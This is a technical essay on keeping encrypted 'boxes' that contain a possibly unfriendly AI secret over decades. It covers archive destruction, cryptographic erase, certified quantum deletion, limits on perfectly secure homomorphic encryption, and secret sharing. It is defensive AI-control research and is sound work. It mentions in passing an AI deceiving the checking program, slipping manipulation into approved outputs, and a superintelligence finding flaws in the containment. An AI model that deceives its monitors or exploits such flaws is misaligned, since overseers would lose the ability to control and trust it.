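Suppose there is a 5 per cent chance that a stranger recorded the run, a 1 per cent chance each year that someone steals the operators' archive, and a 1 per cent chance each year that the encryption breaks. If these events are independent, the chance that someone can read the run within 50 years is about 17 per cent if the operators keep the archive for the whole period. It falls to 4 per cent if they keep the archive for five years, and to 2 per cent if they destroy it immediately. The first two percentages are invented, but the comparison holds whenever theft from the archive is more likely than an outside recording.

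Destroying the archive only after someone announces a break would not eliminate copies stolen earlier, and whoever finds the break may not announce it.

### Clear, purge and destroy

*Guidelines for Media Sanitization* (Chandramouli and Hibbard, 2025), NIST's Special Publication 800-88, is the main US guidance on erasing storage. It defines sanitisation as making access to data infeasible for a given level of effort. The July 2025 draft of its second revision describes three methods of sanitisation, and the final version came out in September.

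To clear a device, the user overwrites every storage location that the normal interface can reach. This stops someone who reads the device through that interface. But a drive may have parts that the interface cannot reach. A drive with 1,024 gigabytes of physical storage might offer the user only 900 and still spread the user's data over all of it. Flash memory also moves data between cells to even out wear, which leaves old copies in places the user cannot overwrite. Some people used to repeat the overwriting up to 39 times, but repetition adds very little protection.

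Purging makes recovery infeasible even with the best laboratory techniques, but may leave the device usable. It usually relies on commands built into the device, so the user must trust that the manufacturer implemented them correctly. Demagnetising can purge older magnetic disks, but existing equipment may be too weak for newer ones, and demagnetising does not reliably erase flash memory.

Destroying a device makes its data unrecoverable and the device unusable. The usual methods are melting, burning, dissolving, grinding and shredding. As devices store more data in less space, a small fragment can hold a lot of it. Chandramouli and Hibbard advise against shredding or grinding storage devices that held anything but the least sensitive data. Bending a drive or shooting a hole through it can leave readable parts.

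The final revision no longer lists detailed techniques. It refers users to the industry standard IEEE 2883, NSA specifications or a standard their own organisation has approved (NIST, 2025).

Disks that hold a box's encrypted program should be melted or burned, the methods Chandramouli and Hibbard reserve for sensitive data on devices with no further use. This costs little, because a three-terabyte ciphertext fits on one disk. A year of traces from one fast sensor would fill about 1,600 disks of 20 terabytes each, which is a good reason not to record them. Operators who rented cloud storage can't destroy the disks themselves, so discarding an encryption key may be the only way to purge their data.

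### Erasing by discarding a key

Many drives encrypt everything they store with an internal key. The user can erase such a drive by having it delete the key, which takes a fraction of a second regardless of how much data the drive holds but leaves the ciphertext in place. Chandramouli and Hibbard call this cryptographic erase and note that undoing it is as hard as breaking the key or the cipher, whichever is weaker.

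A box's recording on such a drive has two layers of encryption, because the drive encrypts ciphertexts that are already under LWE. Deleting the LWE key does not erase the recording, since the public material determines that key. But the drive generates its own key at random, publishes nothing computed from it except the stored data, and can delete the only copy. Anyone who finds the disk after that must break the drive's cipher and then LWE.

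The outer cipher is usually AES, which has a better record than LWE. Since AES's designers published it in 1998, the best attacks on the full 256-bit version with a randomly chosen key have saved only about two bits of work over trying every key. LWE in dimension 256 lost about 55 bits of security in 15 years. A quantum computer would reduce the search for an AES-256 key to about 2^128 steps, which is still infeasible, and no known quantum algorithm does much better. Nobody has proved that AES is secure, though, so cryptographic erase relies on another computational assumption, which melting the disk would avoid.

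If AES has a 0.1 per cent chance of breaking each year and LWE a 1 per cent chance, the chance that both break within 50 years is about 2 per cent, compared with 39 per cent for LWE alone. This assumes that the two breaks are independent, but an AI that was exceptionally good at mathematics might find both.

Poor key management is the more immediate danger. Deleting the drive's key fails if a backup of the key exists elsewhere, or if someone switched on encryption only after storing the data. It also does nothing about copies made through the computer, because the drive decrypts whatever the computer reads. Chandramouli and Hibbard suggest combining methods, for example deleting the key at once and then sending the drive away for destruction. That order suits a box because it protects the data while the drive is in transit.

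The operators could avoid the second assumption by encrypting the disk with a one-time pad. They would then have to destroy a pad as large as the recording, so they might as well destroy the recording.

### Reasons to keep a recording

If an approved output turns out to be harmful, investigators will want to know whether the AI deceived the checking program, the machine malfunctioned or someone tampered with the run. A recording lets them repeat the run and look for the step where it went wrong. They can see the AI's reasoning only if they also have the secret key. Keeping the key with the recording would let a thief read everything without breaking the encryption.

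Operators who still have the original code and inputs can often investigate more safely by encrypting them again under a new key, repeating the run, and having additional checking programs return one-bit answers about it. This requires guarding the original code, which many operators will want to keep anyway. Eavesdroppers could also target the repeated run, so it needs the same shielding as the first.

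A recording can also show that the operators ran the program they claimed to run. This matters if a regulator, a partner or the public has to trust the approved output. An independent machine can repeat the evaluation and compare the final ciphertexts.

The law may forbid operators to destroy recordings. US federal agencies may destroy official records only by the procedures in the Federal Records Act, and Chandramouli and Hibbard advise owners of government systems to consult their records officers before erasing anything. Courts can order companies to preserve evidence. The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, though a research box might fall outside that rule. A law that requires logs does not necessarily require encrypted copies of the whole memory, so operators should find out before the run what they must keep.

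If the AI has interests, erasing the last copy might also wrong it, much as killing a person does, and would rule out restarting it in better conditions. Nobody knows whether current or future AIs have interests, but some developers already take the possibility into account. In November 2025, Anthropic promised to preserve the weights of its publicly released models for at least as long as the company exists, partly because the models might have preferences that matter morally.

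This argument supports keeping a copy of the AI, which need not be a recording of the run. The operators can store the original code offline, which would lose only the memories the AI formed in the box. To preserve those too, they would have to keep a snapshot of its final encrypted memory. Preserving the AI also puts it at risk, because a stranger who broke the encryption could copy it, alter it or run it in ways it would hate. An AI with interests might prefer deletion.

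### Three policies

Operators could keep everything, only hashes and the approved output, or nothing. A hash is a short fingerprint of a file, typically 256 bits long, that anyone with the file can recompute. In practice, nobody can find a different file with the same hash.

| Policy | If the encryption holds | If the encryption falls |
|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | The operators can repeat and investigate the run | Anyone who obtains the archive can read the AI's code, inputs and rejected outputs |
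| Keep hashes and the approved output | The operators can identify the files from the run but cannot repeat it from what they kept | The archive reveals only the approved output |
| Keep nothing | The operators have no answer from the AI and no evidence of what they ran | The operators have nothing for a reader to find |

Under any of the three, a stranger's recording becomes readable if the encryption falls.

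Keeping everything makes sense for a short time, while the operators check the output and an auditor repeats the run. Each additional year gives thieves another chance to steal the data, and the benefit of keeping it shrinks as questions about the run become less likely.

The operators can still use hashes to settle some disputes. If someone publishes a forged recording and claims that it came from the box, its hash will not match. If the operators also have the original code and the random numbers used to encrypt it, they can recreate the encrypted program and show that it matches the hash. Keeping those random numbers is risky, because anyone who obtains them together with the ciphertext can read the program without breaking LWE.

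If the operators hash the unencrypted program, anyone with a guess at the program can test it against the hash. A hash of the encrypted program is much safer. Each program has far more possible ciphertexts than the 2^256 possible hashes, so practically every program of the right length has some ciphertext that matches the hash. Even a reader with unlimited computing power therefore learns almost nothing from the hash, provided that the encryption used plenty of independent random numbers instead of generating them from a short seed.

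Keeping nothing has very little advantage over keeping such hashes, and the operators lose the answer they built the box to get. Keeping nothing is better only if the approved output later looks dangerous, for instance because it contains a subtle attempt to manipulate its readers.

For most boxes, the best policy is to keep everything for a fixed period of weeks or months, with the secret key stored separately, and then destroy all but the hashes and the approved output. Operators legally required to keep more can reduce the risk by storing it offline.

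### Certified deletion

None of this helps when someone else owns the machine, because ordinary data carry no evidence of how often they have been copied. European and Californian law gives people a right to have their data deleted, but Bartusek and Khurana point out in *Cryptography with Certified Deletion* (2022) that no cryptographic method can enforce that right against a dishonest company with ordinary computers.

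Quantum states can avoid this problem because nobody can copy an unknown one. Broadbent and Islam (2019), in *Quantum encryption with certified deletion*, designed the first encryption scheme in which the recipient of a ciphertext can prove its deletion. They compare it to lending someone a locked safe. If the borrower returns the safe without ever having had the key, they cannot get the contents even if the key later becomes public.

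The method uses qubits, the quantum counterparts of bits. A sender can store a bit in a qubit in two ways, called the standard basis and the Hadamard basis. Measuring the qubit in the same basis returns the stored bit, while measuring it in the other returns a random bit and destroys the stored one.

Bartusek and Khurana extended the idea to homomorphic encryption. Their scheme works as follows for one message bit, here 0, with six qubits.

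1. The sender draws the random bits 101101 and stores each in a qubit. The sender also picks the bases at random, here the standard basis for qubits 1, 3 and 6 and the Hadamard basis for qubits 2, 4 and 5.
2. The sender combines the three standard-basis bits with exclusive or, which gives 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 1. This bit serves as a one-time pad for the message and turns the 0 into a 1.
3. The sender encrypts the list of bases and the padded bit with an ordinary homomorphic scheme. The ciphertext consists of this encryption and the six qubits.
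4. To read the message, the key holder decrypts the list, measures qubits 1, 3 and 6 in the standard basis, and removes the pad.
5. To delete the message, the recipient measures all six qubits in the Hadamard basis and sends back the results, for example 001100. This string is the certificate.
6. The sender checks the results for qubits 2, 4 and 5. They should be 0, 1 and 0, and they are.

Someone who breaks LWE the next day can decrypt the list of bases and the padded bit, but the pad no longer exists on the recipient's side. The padded bit 1 could stand for a 0 or a 1, and no amount of computing can determine which. The sender has to keep any notes of the original random bits secret or destroy them.

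A cheating recipient could measure all six qubits in the standard basis and save the results until LWE is broken. The results for qubits 2, 4 and 5 would be random and pass the check only one time in eight. With 256 qubits, about half of them in the Hadamard basis, the probability of passing would be about 2^−128. In that rare case, the recipient would pass the check and still have the message. The guarantee is therefore that a recipient will almost never both pass the check and learn anything about the message.

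### What the proof assumes

LWE must hold until the recipient has produced the certificate. A recipient who can already break LWE can decrypt the list of bases, measure each qubit in the right basis, read the message and still return a perfect certificate. Certified deletion thus shortens the time the encryption has to last. If the deletion succeeds at the end of a run, the earlier condition r + x < z becomes r < z, so the encryption has to outlast the run but not the secrecy period.

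Broadbent and Islam's original scheme does not assume that any computational problem is hard, because it uses a secret key shared in advance. However, each key can be used only once, and the recipient must not learn it before producing the deletion certificate. The scheme also does not support computing on the encrypted data.

In *Quantum Proofs of Deletion for Learning with Errors*, Poremba (2022) built the first homomorphic scheme with certified deletion directly from LWE. The ciphertext is a quantum superposition of a huge number of LWE ciphertexts of the same bit. Measuring it directly gives one of them at random, which the key holder decrypts as usual. To delete it, the recipient applies a quantum Fourier transform before measuring and gets a vector x of small numbers that satisfies A·x = y mod q. The matrix A is the public key, and the sender publishes y with the ciphertext.

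Anyone can check such a certificate. In a toy case with q = 64, A = (5, 12, 1) and y = 59, the vector x = (1, −1, 2) is valid because 5 − 12 + 2 = −5, which is 59 modulo 64. In a real scheme, A has many rows, and finding a valid x without the quantum state is a hard lattice problem.

Poremba's proof depended on a conjecture about a hash function. *Constant-Rate Certified Deletion* (Chung, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that other researchers have since proved the conjecture, assuming that LWE is hard. A more important limitation for a box is that Poremba's definition of security covers only a reader who gets the secret key after the deletion but has limited computing power. It guarantees nothing against a reader who can break LWE by then. Bartusek and Khurana's definition also covers that reader, and according to Chung and colleagues it has become the standard.

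In Bartusek and Khurana's scheme, only someone who knows the random bits and bases can check the certificate. *Publicly Verifiable Deletion from Minimal Assumptions* (2023) removes this restriction by adding digital signatures, so an outside auditor could confirm the deletion.

### Running a program before deleting it

A certificate is possible only if the machine can restore the original qubits after using them. The machine has to evaluate the program without measuring anything and send the encrypted result to the operators as a quantum state. The operators decrypt it on their own quantum computer and read the answer. Reading it leaves the state practically undisturbed if every part of the superposition decrypts to the same answer. They then reverse the decryption and return the state, and the machine reverses the evaluation. The machine can measure the qubits and produce the certificate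 only after that.

Bartusek and Khurana prove that this is secure if the machine follows the procedure during the evaluation, even if it cheats in any way afterward. They left open the case where it cheats during the evaluation, which nobody had proved secure.

The deletion fails if someone measures the state early. For example, a dishonest owner might run the evaluation, measure the result to get an ordinary ciphertext of the AI's output, and store it. The measurement disturbs the state, so the machine can no longer reverse the evaluation and produce a valid certificate. The operators would see the failure, but they could not recover the stolen ciphertext, and only LWE would then protect it.

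The same physics applies to emissions. A radio signal that reveals the standard-basis bits amounts to a measurement of the qubits, whether or not anyone receives it. If the recipient is defined to include the machine's surroundings and every eavesdropper, a valid certificate also rules out useful traces in a stranger's archive, which incineration cannot do. This is an inference from the theorem about simple storage. The proof for a full evaluation does not strictly cover it, because a machine that leaks during the evaluation is not following the procedure.

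### The hardware it would take

Storing and deleting a message is feasible with current technology. Broadbent and Islam's scheme only requires the two sides to prepare and measure single qubits, and it tolerates some noise. *High-Dimensional Quantum Certified Deletion* (2023) reports a laboratory demonstration with photons, including quantum states with more than two levels. A recipient who wants to wait before deciding whether to delete the message also needs a quantum memory.

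Size has been another obstacle. Earlier schemes that met the strict definition without idealised assumptions needed qubits in proportion to the security parameter for each bit of the message. At 128 qubits per bit, a one-gigabyte program would need about a trillion qubits. Chung and colleagues reduced this for long messages to little more than one qubit per bit, or just over 8 billion for the same program. Their method covers homomorphic encryption.

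The evaluation needs far more, because the machine would also have to hold the homomorphic ciphertexts in superposition. Those for the program take up three terabytes, which would require 24 trillion qubits. The machine would also have to protect all of these qubits from errors for the whole run and save enough intermediate results to reverse every step. No existing quantum computer is close to being able to do this.

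A box on an ordinary computer cannot use certified deletion, because it would have to measure the qubits to load the program into ordinary memory, and after that nobody could produce a valid certificate.

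## Secrecy that does not rest on a hard problem

If a box's ciphertexts had perfect secrecy, no discovery would ever make strangers' recordings of them readable. Public-key encryption cannot provide this, because the public key determines the secret key. The operators would need a secret key at least as long as the program, and the machine would have to compute without access to that key.

### Why one ordinary machine cannot do it

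A homomorphic scheme is compact if the work of decrypting a result does not depend on the computation that produced it. A box needs a compact scheme because otherwise the machine could return the encrypted program, and the operators would have to decrypt it and run it themselves.

A compact scheme with perfect secrecy would also solve private information retrieval. In this problem, a server stores n bits, and a user wants to read bit number i without the server learning i. The user sends i encrypted, and the server evaluates a circuit that selects the bit at that position and returns one encrypted bit. In a one-gigabyte database, the position is a 33-bit number. If each encrypted bit takes up 10,000 bits, the user and server exchange 34 ciphertexts, or about 43 kilobytes. *Single-Database Private Information Retrieval from Fully Homomorphic Encryption* describes a protocol of this kind, which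 keeps i private as long as the encryption is semantically secure.

Chor, Goldreich and colleagues proved in *Private Information Retrieval* that, with perfect secrecy, the user and a single server must exchange at least n bits, so the user can do no better than download the whole database.

The proof works by counting conversations. A four-bit database has 16 possible contents, but an exchange of three bits allows only eight different conversations. At least two databases, say 1011 and 1001, must therefore share a possible conversation when the user wants bit 1. Since the server must not learn which bit the user wants, that conversation must also be possible with both databases when the user wants bit 3. Bit 3 is 1 in the first database and 0 in the second, but the user sees the same conversation and gives the same answer, which is wrong for one of the databases. Random choices by the user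 don't help, because the same choices fit the conversation with either database.

A general-purpose box could also answer these queries, with "output bit i" as the encrypted program and the database as public data that the machine feeds to the interpreter. So a box cannot have perfect secrecy if its ciphertexts stay small no matter how much public data it reads.

### Terrisse's plan for a quantum box

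Lysandre Terrisse, who later wrote *A Solution to Cryptographic Boxes for Unfriendly AI*, hoped in 2023 that a quantum computer could avoid this limit. He planned to use a scheme based on the quantum one-time pad, from Liang's *Symmetric quantum fully homomorphic encryption with perfect security* (2013).

The quantum pad uses two operations, X and Z. X swaps 0 and 1, and Z does the same to a bit stored in the Hadamard basis. For each qubit, the sender tosses two coins to get key bits a and b, then applies X if a is 1 and Z if b is 1. To anyone without the key, the result is a completely random qubit.

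Quantum computers can run any program using gates on single qubits and the CNOT gate, which flips a target qubit if a control qubit is 1. Liang replaces each gate with a version adjusted to the key, so that the result is encrypted under the same key. Each single-qubit gate becomes one gate and each CNOT becomes at most three, so the encrypted computation has at most three times as many gates. Terrisse wanted to build a tool that would encrypt quantum programs this way, along with a security proof that a computer could check. Even then, he put the probability that a superintelligence would find a flaw at about 95 per cent.

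The machine needs the key to adjust the gates, so, as Liang acknowledges, only the key's owner can process the data, and anyone else who received the key could decrypt the data. A machine built this way could leak its key through its emissions.

In 2024, Terrisse found a second flaw, which helps even a reader who sees only the ciphertext. Suppose the target bit is 1 and the key flips only the control bit. If the control bit is 0, the ciphertext is 11, and it stays the same because a CNOT does nothing when the control bit is 0. If the control bit is 1, the ciphertext is 01, and the CNOT changes it to 00. A reader who notices whether the ciphertext changed therefore learns the control bit.

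Longer computations leak in the same way. If a program returns to its starting state every two steps on one input and every three steps on another, the ciphertext repeats at the same intervals.

Liang's proof shows that the ciphertext looks random before a gate and after it, but only when each ciphertext is viewed alone. A recording contains both, and the key does not change between them. Someone with the recording can compare the two ciphertexts as they would compare two messages encrypted with the same pad.

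### The repair and the T gate

Terrisse repaired part of the scheme by separating the key from the ciphertext. One machine holds the qubits and applies the ordinary gates unchanged, while a second machine holds the key and updates it after each gate. This works for H, S and CNOT, which generate the Clifford gates. H switches a qubit between the standard and Hadamard bases, and S shifts the phase of the qubit's 1 part by a quarter turn.

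| Gate | Update of the key |
|---|---|
| H | Swap a and b |
| S | Replace b with a ⊕ b |
| CNOT | Add the control's a to the target's a, and the target's b to the control's b, using exclusive or |

For example, applying X and then H has the same effect as applying H and then Z. A key of a = 1, b = 0 before the gate therefore becomes a = 0, b = 1 afterwards, and the first machine does not need this information.

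Clifford gates alone cannot run every program. Lai and Chung (2017) point out in *On Statistically-Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption* that an ordinary computer can simulate them efficiently when the inputs are ordinary bits. General computation needs at least one more kind of gate, usually T, which shifts the phase by an eighth of a turn.

The T gate fails because applying X and then T is equivalent, up to an undetectable overall phase, to applying T, then X, then S. If a is 1, an unwanted S remains on the qubit, and no change to a and b can account for it. The first machine could remove the S only if it were given the value of a. For an ordinary bit, a is the whole pad, so revealing it would reveal the message. Terrisse's computer search found no safe way to evaluate T without extra qubits.

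*Teleportation-based quantum homomorphic encryption scheme with quasi-compactness and perfect security* (2018) presents another approach, a quasi-compact scheme, in which the work of decryption may grow with the number of T gates. A long AI run might contain trillions of these gates, so the operators would have to do much of the work they wanted the machine to do.

### What the quantum theorems rule out

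A general result was already an obstacle to Terrisse's plan. Yu, Pérez-Delgado and Fitzsimons (2014) proved in *Limitations on information theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption* that a scheme with perfect secrecy and no errors must return a ciphertext of at least log₂|S| qubits, where |S| is the number of different operations the scheme permits.

If the ciphertext carries no information about the input, the key holder keeps all of that information. The returned qubits can then only specify which operation the key holder should apply to it during decryption. By an earlier theorem, quantum states that encode different operations must be perfectly distinguishable, and k qubits can have at most 2^k perfectly distinguishable states.

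There are (2^n)! reversible operations on n bits. A scheme that permits all of them needs about 8,800 qubits for 10-bit inputs and about 42 trillion for 40-bit inputs.

Accepting a tiny leak doesn't solve the problem. Lai and Chung showed this using quantum private information retrieval, which, like the classical version, requires communication proportional to the size of the database. Suppose a scheme turns each bit into 1,000 qubits and has error and leakage rates of 0.0001. A user could then query a database of 100 million bits by exchanging 28 ciphertexts, or 28,000 qubits. The lower bound is 80 million qubits, so the scheme can't exist. Since looking up a bit is a classical computation, the result also applies to quantum schemes that run only classical programs.

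Newman (2018), in *Further Limitations on Information-Theoretically Secure Quantum Homomorphic Encryption*, gives a bound for larger leaks. If ciphertexts of different messages may differ by ε, on a scale from 0 for identical to 1 for perfectly distinguishable, a scheme that can evaluate every yes-or-no function of n bits must exchange at least

2^n · (1 − H(ε))

qubits, where H(ε) = −ε·log₂ ε − (1 − ε)·log₂(1 − ε). At ε = 0.1, this is still 0.53·2^n.

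### What they leave possible

These theorems apply to schemes that permit every function. Operators who decide in advance how long a box will run need only a levelled scheme, which handles computations up to a fixed size. As Newman stresses, the bounds do not rule out a levelled scheme with perfect secrecy. Describing a circuit of a trillion gates takes about 80 bits per gate, or ten terabytes, so the counting argument requires no more than that. A box that always runs the same public interpreter may need even less.

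Nobody has built an efficient levelled scheme with perfect secrecy for general programs. Newman cites work by Scott Aaronson and colleagues that gives evidence against the most natural design, in which the operators send one message and receive one reply. Their evidence depends on widely believed conjectures about computation, so it is not a proof.

Some restricted schemes work. Lai and Chung give one for circuits whose gates all commute with Z, so the machine can apply them without adjusting for a pad made only of Z operations. *A quantum approach to homomorphic encryption* (2014) handles a broader class of computations, but a reader may still learn a limited amount. Neither scheme could run an arbitrary AI program.

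*Privacy and correctness trade-offs for information-theoretically secure quantum homomorphic encryption* (2022) finds limits even for some schemes that allow only restricted computations. Those limits also involve hiding the server's circuit from the user, which a box with a public interpreter does not need to do.

The main way around the theorems is for the client and server to interact during the computation. In blind quantum computation, a client sends randomly prepared qubits to a quantum server and then directs its measurements step by step. The server learns neither the data nor the program, however much computing power it has. Anne Broadbent, Joseph Fitzsimons and Elham Kashefi published a general version in 2009. To use this method for a box, the client would have to stay connected for the whole run and keep its secrets from leaking, and the server would need to be a large quantum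 computer.

### Splitting a program among ordinary machines

Chor and colleagues avoided their own lower bound by using two servers instead of one. To read bit 3 of the database 1011, the user picks a random set of positions, say 1 and 4, and asks the first server for the exclusive or of those bits, which is 1 ⊕ 1 = 0. The user then adds position 3 to the set and asks the second server for the exclusive or of all three bits, which is 1 ⊕ 1 ⊕ 1 = 1. The two answers differ, so bit 3 is 1. Each server receives a completely random set, which reveals nothing about which bit the user wanted. More elaborate versions need far less than n bits of communication.

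Michael Ben-Or, Shafi Goldwasser and Avi Wigderson proved in 1988 that several machines can carry out any computation this way. The secrecy is perfect as long as fewer than half of the machines pool what they know, or fewer than a third if those machines may also deviate from the protocol.

To share a secret number s among three machines, the operators pick a random number r and give machine x the value s + r·x. The values lie on a straight line that meets the vertical axis at s. The example below adds 5 and 9 with arithmetic modulo 17, using r = 3 for the first number and r = 12 for the second.

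| | Machine 1 | Machine 2 | Machine 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shares of 5 | 8 | 11 | 14 |
| Shares of 9 | 4 | 16 | 11 |
| Sum modulo 17 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

Each machine adds its own two shares without contacting the others. The sums fall by 2 from one machine to the next, so the value at position 0 is 14, which is 5 + 9.

Machine 1's share of the first number is 8. The secret could be 0 with r = 8, 1 with r = 7, and so on through all 17 possibilities. Each is equally likely, so this share alone reveals nothing about the secret.

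The machines have to communicate to multiply. If each machine multiplies its two shares, the results are 15, 6 and 1 modulo 17. These values lie on a parabola instead of a line, so all three are needed to recover the product. The formula gives 3·15 − 3·6 + 1 = 28, which equals 5·9 modulo 17, since both reduce to 11. To return to a line, each machine splits its value into three fresh shares and distributes them. Every machine then combines the shares it holds using the same formula, and the results are shares of the product on a new random line.

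Anyone who taps all the links can reconstruct the values from these fresh shares, so the links need one-time pads instead of ordinary encryption. Each multiplication sends six numbers between the machines. If each number is one byte, a run with a trillion multiplications would use six terabytes of pad, which fits on a disk.

### Keeping the recordings apart

The shares from two machines determine the line and therefore the secret, so an eavesdropper with good traces of both can reconstruct the AI's code the same day. The secrecy depends on nobody recording enough of the machines.

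If a stranger has a 5 per cent chance of recording each machine, independently of the others, the chance of recording at least two of three is about 0.7 per cent. With five machines, any three of which can reconstruct the secret, it is about 0.1 per cent. But an antenna outside a room that contains all the machines might record every one. If there is a 1 per cent chance of that, adding machines to the room cannot bring the risk below 1 per cent. The machines should therefore be in different buildings, with different owners and different suppliers.

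Owners may also cooperate with each other. Chor and colleagues expect database servers not to, because a company caught cheating would be severely damaged, like a bank caught in fraud. They add that users with more to lose than the server should not rely on this. That warning applies to the operators of a dangerous AI, who have more to lose than the server does.

Eavesdroppers who recorded one machine each could still combine their recordings decades later. Operators can make this harder by having the machines refresh their shares during the run. In the example, adding 6, 12 and 18 to the shares 8, 11 and 14 gives 14, 6 and 15 modulo 17, which still represent the secret 5. Someone who combines machine 1's old share, 8, with machine 2's new share, 6, gets 10 instead of 5. An eavesdropper then has to record two machines during the same period to recover the secret, provided the machines erase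 their old shares.

Destroying the disks also protects the data better than it does with LWE ciphertexts. If nobody recorded two of the three machines and the operators destroy those machines' disks, a stranger's recording of the third is permanently useless.

### Two homomorphic schemes at once

Operators who must use a single machine could combine two homomorphic schemes so that a reader has to break both. With nesting, they encrypt the program under scheme A, then encrypt the ciphertexts under scheme B. The machine uses B to run A's evaluation homomorphically. Breaking B alone reveals only A's ciphertexts, and breaking A doesn't help while B still hides them.

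The overheads multiply, so if each scheme slows a program by a factor of a thousand to a million, the two together slow it by a factor of a million to a trillion. An hour of ordinary computing would then take between 114 years and 114 million years. If each layer makes the data 3,000 times larger, a one-gigabyte program becomes nine petabytes.

Splitting the data looks cheaper. The operators write each bit x as x₁ ⊕ x₂, with x₁ random, and encrypt x₁ under A and x₂ under B. A reader who breaks one scheme gets only random bits. The machine can compute an exclusive or separately under each scheme, but multiplying x by y gives

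x₁y₁ ⊕ x₁y₂ ⊕ x₂y₁ ⊕ x₂y₂.

Each of the two middle terms combines a bit encrypted under A with a bit encrypted under B, so neither scheme alone can compute them. Splitting is therefore useful for storage, but general computation on one machine still needs nesting or something similar.

The benefit depends on whether the two schemes would break for the same reason. Suppose each has a 1 per cent chance of breaking every year, or about 39 per cent over 50 years. If the breaks are independent, the chance that both schemes break within 50 years is 0.395², or about 16 per cent. If half of each scheme's yearly risk comes from discoveries that would break both, the chance of such a discovery within 50 years is 1 − 0.995^50, or 22 per cent. Separate breaks of the two schemes add another 4 percentage points, bringing the total to 26 per cent.

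| Share of the yearly risk common to both schemes | Both broken within 50 years, at 1% a year each | Both broken within 50 years, at 0.1% a year each |
|---|---|---|
| None | 16% | 0.2% |
| One fifth | 19% | 1.1% |
| Half | 26% | 2.5% |
| Four fifths | 34% | 3.9% |
| All | 39% | 4.9% |

When two schemes are each strong, even a small risk common to both removes most of the benefit of combining them. If each has a 0.1 per cent risk of being broken per year, and one fifth of that risk is common to both, then both being broken is about five times as likely as it would be if the schemes were independent.

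### The shortage of unrelated schemes

Nearly all practical homomorphic schemes rest on lattice problems, so an attack on one is likely to threaten the others. BFV, CKKS and TFHE use LWE or ring-LWE. Nesting a ring-LWE scheme with a plain-LWE scheme would protect against attacks that exploit the ring structure, but an efficient attack on plain LWE would break both, because ring-LWE equations are LWE equations with extra structure. The pair is only as secure as plain LWE, so the operators could get the same protection from plain LWE alone.

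Schemes based on the approximate common divisor problem have a similar drawback. Jung Hee Cheon and Damien Stehlé showed in 2015 that, for suitable parameters, a method for solving this problem would also solve LWE. A break of the common-divisor scheme would therefore probably also break the LWE-based scheme paired with it.

In 2022, Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai found a way to use obfuscation to build fully homomorphic encryption without lattices. Their construction is far too slow to run a useful program. It also relies on elliptic curves, so a large quantum computer would break it.

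Secret sharing is a better partner for LWE because it depends on physical separation. Three machines can hold shares of the LWE ciphertexts and carry out the homomorphic evaluation together. Most of the evaluation is addition and multiplication modulo q, which the machines can do on shares, but rounding takes extra steps. A recording of one machine reveals nothing. Someone with recordings of two can recover the LWE ciphertexts but must still decrypt them.

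If there is a 5 per cent chance that a stranger records any given machine and a 39 per cent chance that LWE is broken within 50 years, an ordinary box has about a 2 per cent chance of becoming readable through such a recording. Nesting two schemes whose breaks are independent reduces this to 0.8 per cent. Sharing LWE ciphertexts among three machines reduces it to 0.3 per cent, or to 0.7 per cent if there is also a 1 per cent chance that one eavesdropper records all three. The slowdown from sharing is probably far below the thousandfold slowdown of a second homomorphic layer, since Terrisse's demonstration of secret sharing ran at about a third of normal speed, but nobody appears to have measured it for homomorphic evaluation.
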